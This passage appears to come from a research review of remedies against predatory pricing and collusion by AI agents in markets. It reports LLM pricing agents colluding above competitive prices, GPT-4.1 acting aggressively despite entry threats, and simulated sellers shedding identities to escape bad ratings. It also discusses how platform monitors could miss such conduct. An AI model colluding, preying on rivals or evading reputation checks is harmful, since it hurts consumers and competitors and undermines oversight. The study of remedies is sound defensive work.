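### Later gain: price rules, agreements and referees

In *Hunting Unicorns?*, Edlin, Roux and colleagues (2019) tested three rules on 228 students playing firms in four-period markets. An established firm had a unit cost of 20, and a potential rival had one of 30. Each paid 250 a period to be in the market, and a firm that left could not return. Without any of these rules, established firms charged about 50 until a rival entered, cut the price to 35 on average, and returned to about 50 once the rival left.

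| Rule | Rivals entering at the first chance | Consumers' gain per period, experienced players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52% | 565 (average with the next row) |
| No prices below cost | 45% | 565 (average with the row above) |
| No price rise after a rival leaves | 61% | 664 |
| No cut of more than 20% after a rival enters | 73% | 697 |

The ban on prices below cost, a simple version of the American test, made no useful difference. Even without the ban, no established firm had sold below its own cost, because a price of 35 was enough to make the rival lose money.

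The ban on later price rises is meant to stop a firm from recouping its losses after a rival leaves. A firm that cuts its price to 35 has to keep it there, and prices after the rival left averaged 39. The limit on price cuts applies while the rival is still in the market. A firm charging 50 can't go below 40, a price at which the rival can still earn a profit. To be able to cut to 37, where the rival loses money, a firm has to charge no more than 46 from the start. By the last rounds, 59% of firms were starting at 46 or less.

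Both rules had drawbacks. Firms competed less hard while they shared the market, and the limit on price cuts drew in so many high-cost rivals that total welfare was the lowest of the four. The price cuts were also the established firm's most profitable response at the time, so they sacrificed no profit and were not predation in the strict sense. A marketplace could still apply either rule to software agents using only its price records, without knowing anyone's costs or motives.

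**Easy re-entry.** The theoretical case for this remedy is McGee's point about reopened refineries. The students' markets did not allow re-entry, so they do not test it. In Parekh's experiment, the threat of entry did not stop GPT-4.1 from acting aggressively. Re-entry can also help offenders. Reid and colleagues note that a record of past conduct is useless if an agent can return under a new name. Karten and colleagues also simulated a used-car market in which a dishonest seller replaced each identity when its rating fell too low.

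**Enforceable agreements.** *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language-model set-ups in four games where each player gains by cheating. Scores ran from 0, when everybody cheats, to 1, when everybody cooperates. The average was 0.07 without any countermeasure, 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, 0.70 when agents could hand their decision to a mediator, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts with automatic payments. It was only 0.23 to 0.32 when agents saw a stranger's past conduct.

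In one of these games, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the victim gets 0. If a contract makes a lone cheat give its victim 2, cheating leaves it with 1, so both players do better to cooperate.

The games had no budgets and no way to remove a rival. In the bargaining example with a discount factor of 0.9 and a removal cost of 1, a contract would need a penalty above 14 to deter removal, because removing the rival yields 14 more than cooperating. The removed rival could not collect the penalty, so a third party would have to hold the money in advance.

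**A referee that acts on complaints** is untested as a remedy for strategic harm. The management in Vending-Bench Arena accepted reports but never acted on them. Researchers have built referees for other purposes. In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated citizens file lawsuits and a language-model judge sets compensation and penalties. *Institutional AI* (2026) compares fines and credits for colluding agents with a written ban and with no rules. One of its warning signs, an unusually concentrated market, would also appear after a bankruptcy, whatever the cause.

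A referee's penalties must be large enough to make up for justified complaints that fail. A gains 4 by draining B's budget. If the referee upholds only half of the justified complaints, the penalty must exceed 8, but A has only 8 left after the auction. An agent with a fixed budget may therefore be unable to pay a penalty large enough to deter it. False complaints are another risk, because the rival must spend time and money answering them. Reid and colleagues also warn that disputes move at human speed, and propose cancellation periods for large commitments.

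### Do lower prices make predation easier?

Rules against collusion push prices down, which might help a predator. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, had two agents based on DeepSeek-V3.1 sell competing products for 300 rounds at a unit cost of 1. If the firms competed in a single round, the equilibrium price would be 1.47. If they acted as one monopolist, it would be 1.93. Under a prompt that told agents not to undermine profitability, average prices over the last 50 rounds were:

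| Measure | Average price | Runs above the competitive price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.73 | 7 of 7 |
| A warning that a regulator is watching | 1.58 | 6 of 7 |
| A hidden penalty on prices above 1.47 | 1.51 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller with random prices near 1.47 | 1.33 | 0 of 7 |

Adding the third seller lowers the competitive price to 1.39, and the agents charged less than that. Garra cautions that this may reflect excessive pressure, and calls the results exploratory because they come from one model and seven runs per condition. Prices stayed above cost and no seller could go bankrupt, so the experiment can't show whether low prices lead to predation.

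A rule against collusion could make it more profitable to prey on a rival. In the earlier example, a firm that normally earned 10 a round needed three rounds to recoup two rounds of preying. If the rule cuts its normal profit to 4, the sacrifice falls from 15 to 9 a round and the later gain rises from 12 to 18 a round, so the firm needs only one round to recoup. The rival also earns less under the rule, so it probably has smaller reserves.

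Garra's demand formula gives a similar result for the penalty but a different one for the third seller. It implies that each agent earns about 34 a round if the two collude perfectly, 22 if they compete, and 55 if it is alone. A colluder therefore gains about 21 a round by removing the other agent, and a competitor gains about 33. With the third seller present, an agent earns about 14 while competing and 22 once the other agent has gone, a gain of only 8. An extra seller can thus lower prices and make predation less rewarding if nobody can drive it out, though an ordinary newcomer with limited cash might be driven out too.

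The hidden penalty could also reduce recoupment if it continued after a rival left. The penalty would take about 15 of the 55 at the price a lone seller would choose. But a regulator looking for collusion has little reason to watch a firm that has no rivals to collude with.

Measures against price wars can push prices too high. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), participants built pricing programs, and some received warnings about price wars, ready-made strategies or advice from a language model. Most of these interventions raised market prices, because participants set higher starting prices and designed more cooperative programs.

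### Watching for sacrifice and recoupment

A platform could monitor prices and profits for signs of predation and penalise the firm responsible. No one appears to have tested this on a live market. Calculating the predatory-incentive measure requires each firm's costs and benchmark profits, which a platform usually doesn't know.

Such a monitor might wrongly accuse the survivor of a price race. It would miss the established firms in the student experiment and bidders who drain a rival's budget without gaining from it. Its warnings would also come late, since recoupment starts only after the rival has left.

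Reid and colleagues recommend that platforms monitor all participants together and pause trading automatically when something looks wrong. The signs of collusion they list are mostly synchronised prices and bids. A monitor for predation would also need to compare each seller's prices with its rivals' balances, and the platform would have to hide those balances from the other agents.

### The remedies compared

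An agent's owner can adopt some of these measures alone, but most need a platform or a regulator.

| Remedy | Condition it removes | Status against strategic harm | Who must act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens with a fixed cost per bid | Ability | Argued from theory | Platform |
| Hidden budgets | Ability | Argued from theory; a related test found no effect | Owner, with the platform's help |
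| Limit on price cuts after entry | Ability | Tested with people | Platform or regulator |
| Refreshed budgets | Carry-over | Argued from theory; a related test supports it | Owner or platform |
| Bankruptcy protection | Carry-over | Argued from theory | Platform or insurer |
| Ban on price rises after exit | Later gain | Tested with people | Platform or regulator |
| Easy re-entry | Later gain | Argued from theory | Platform |
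| Enforceable agreements | Later gain | Untested; tested against cheating | Both parties and an enforcer |
| Referee acting on complaints | Later gain | Untested | Platform |
| Monitoring for sacrifice and recoupment | Later gain, if penalties follow | Untested | Platform or regulator |
| A third seller that nobody can drive out | Later gain | Untested; tested against collusion | Platform or regulator |
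| Stabilising instructions or training | Willingness | Untested; tested against price races | Owner |
| Warning about a regulator | Willingness | Untested; tested against collusion | Owner or regulator |
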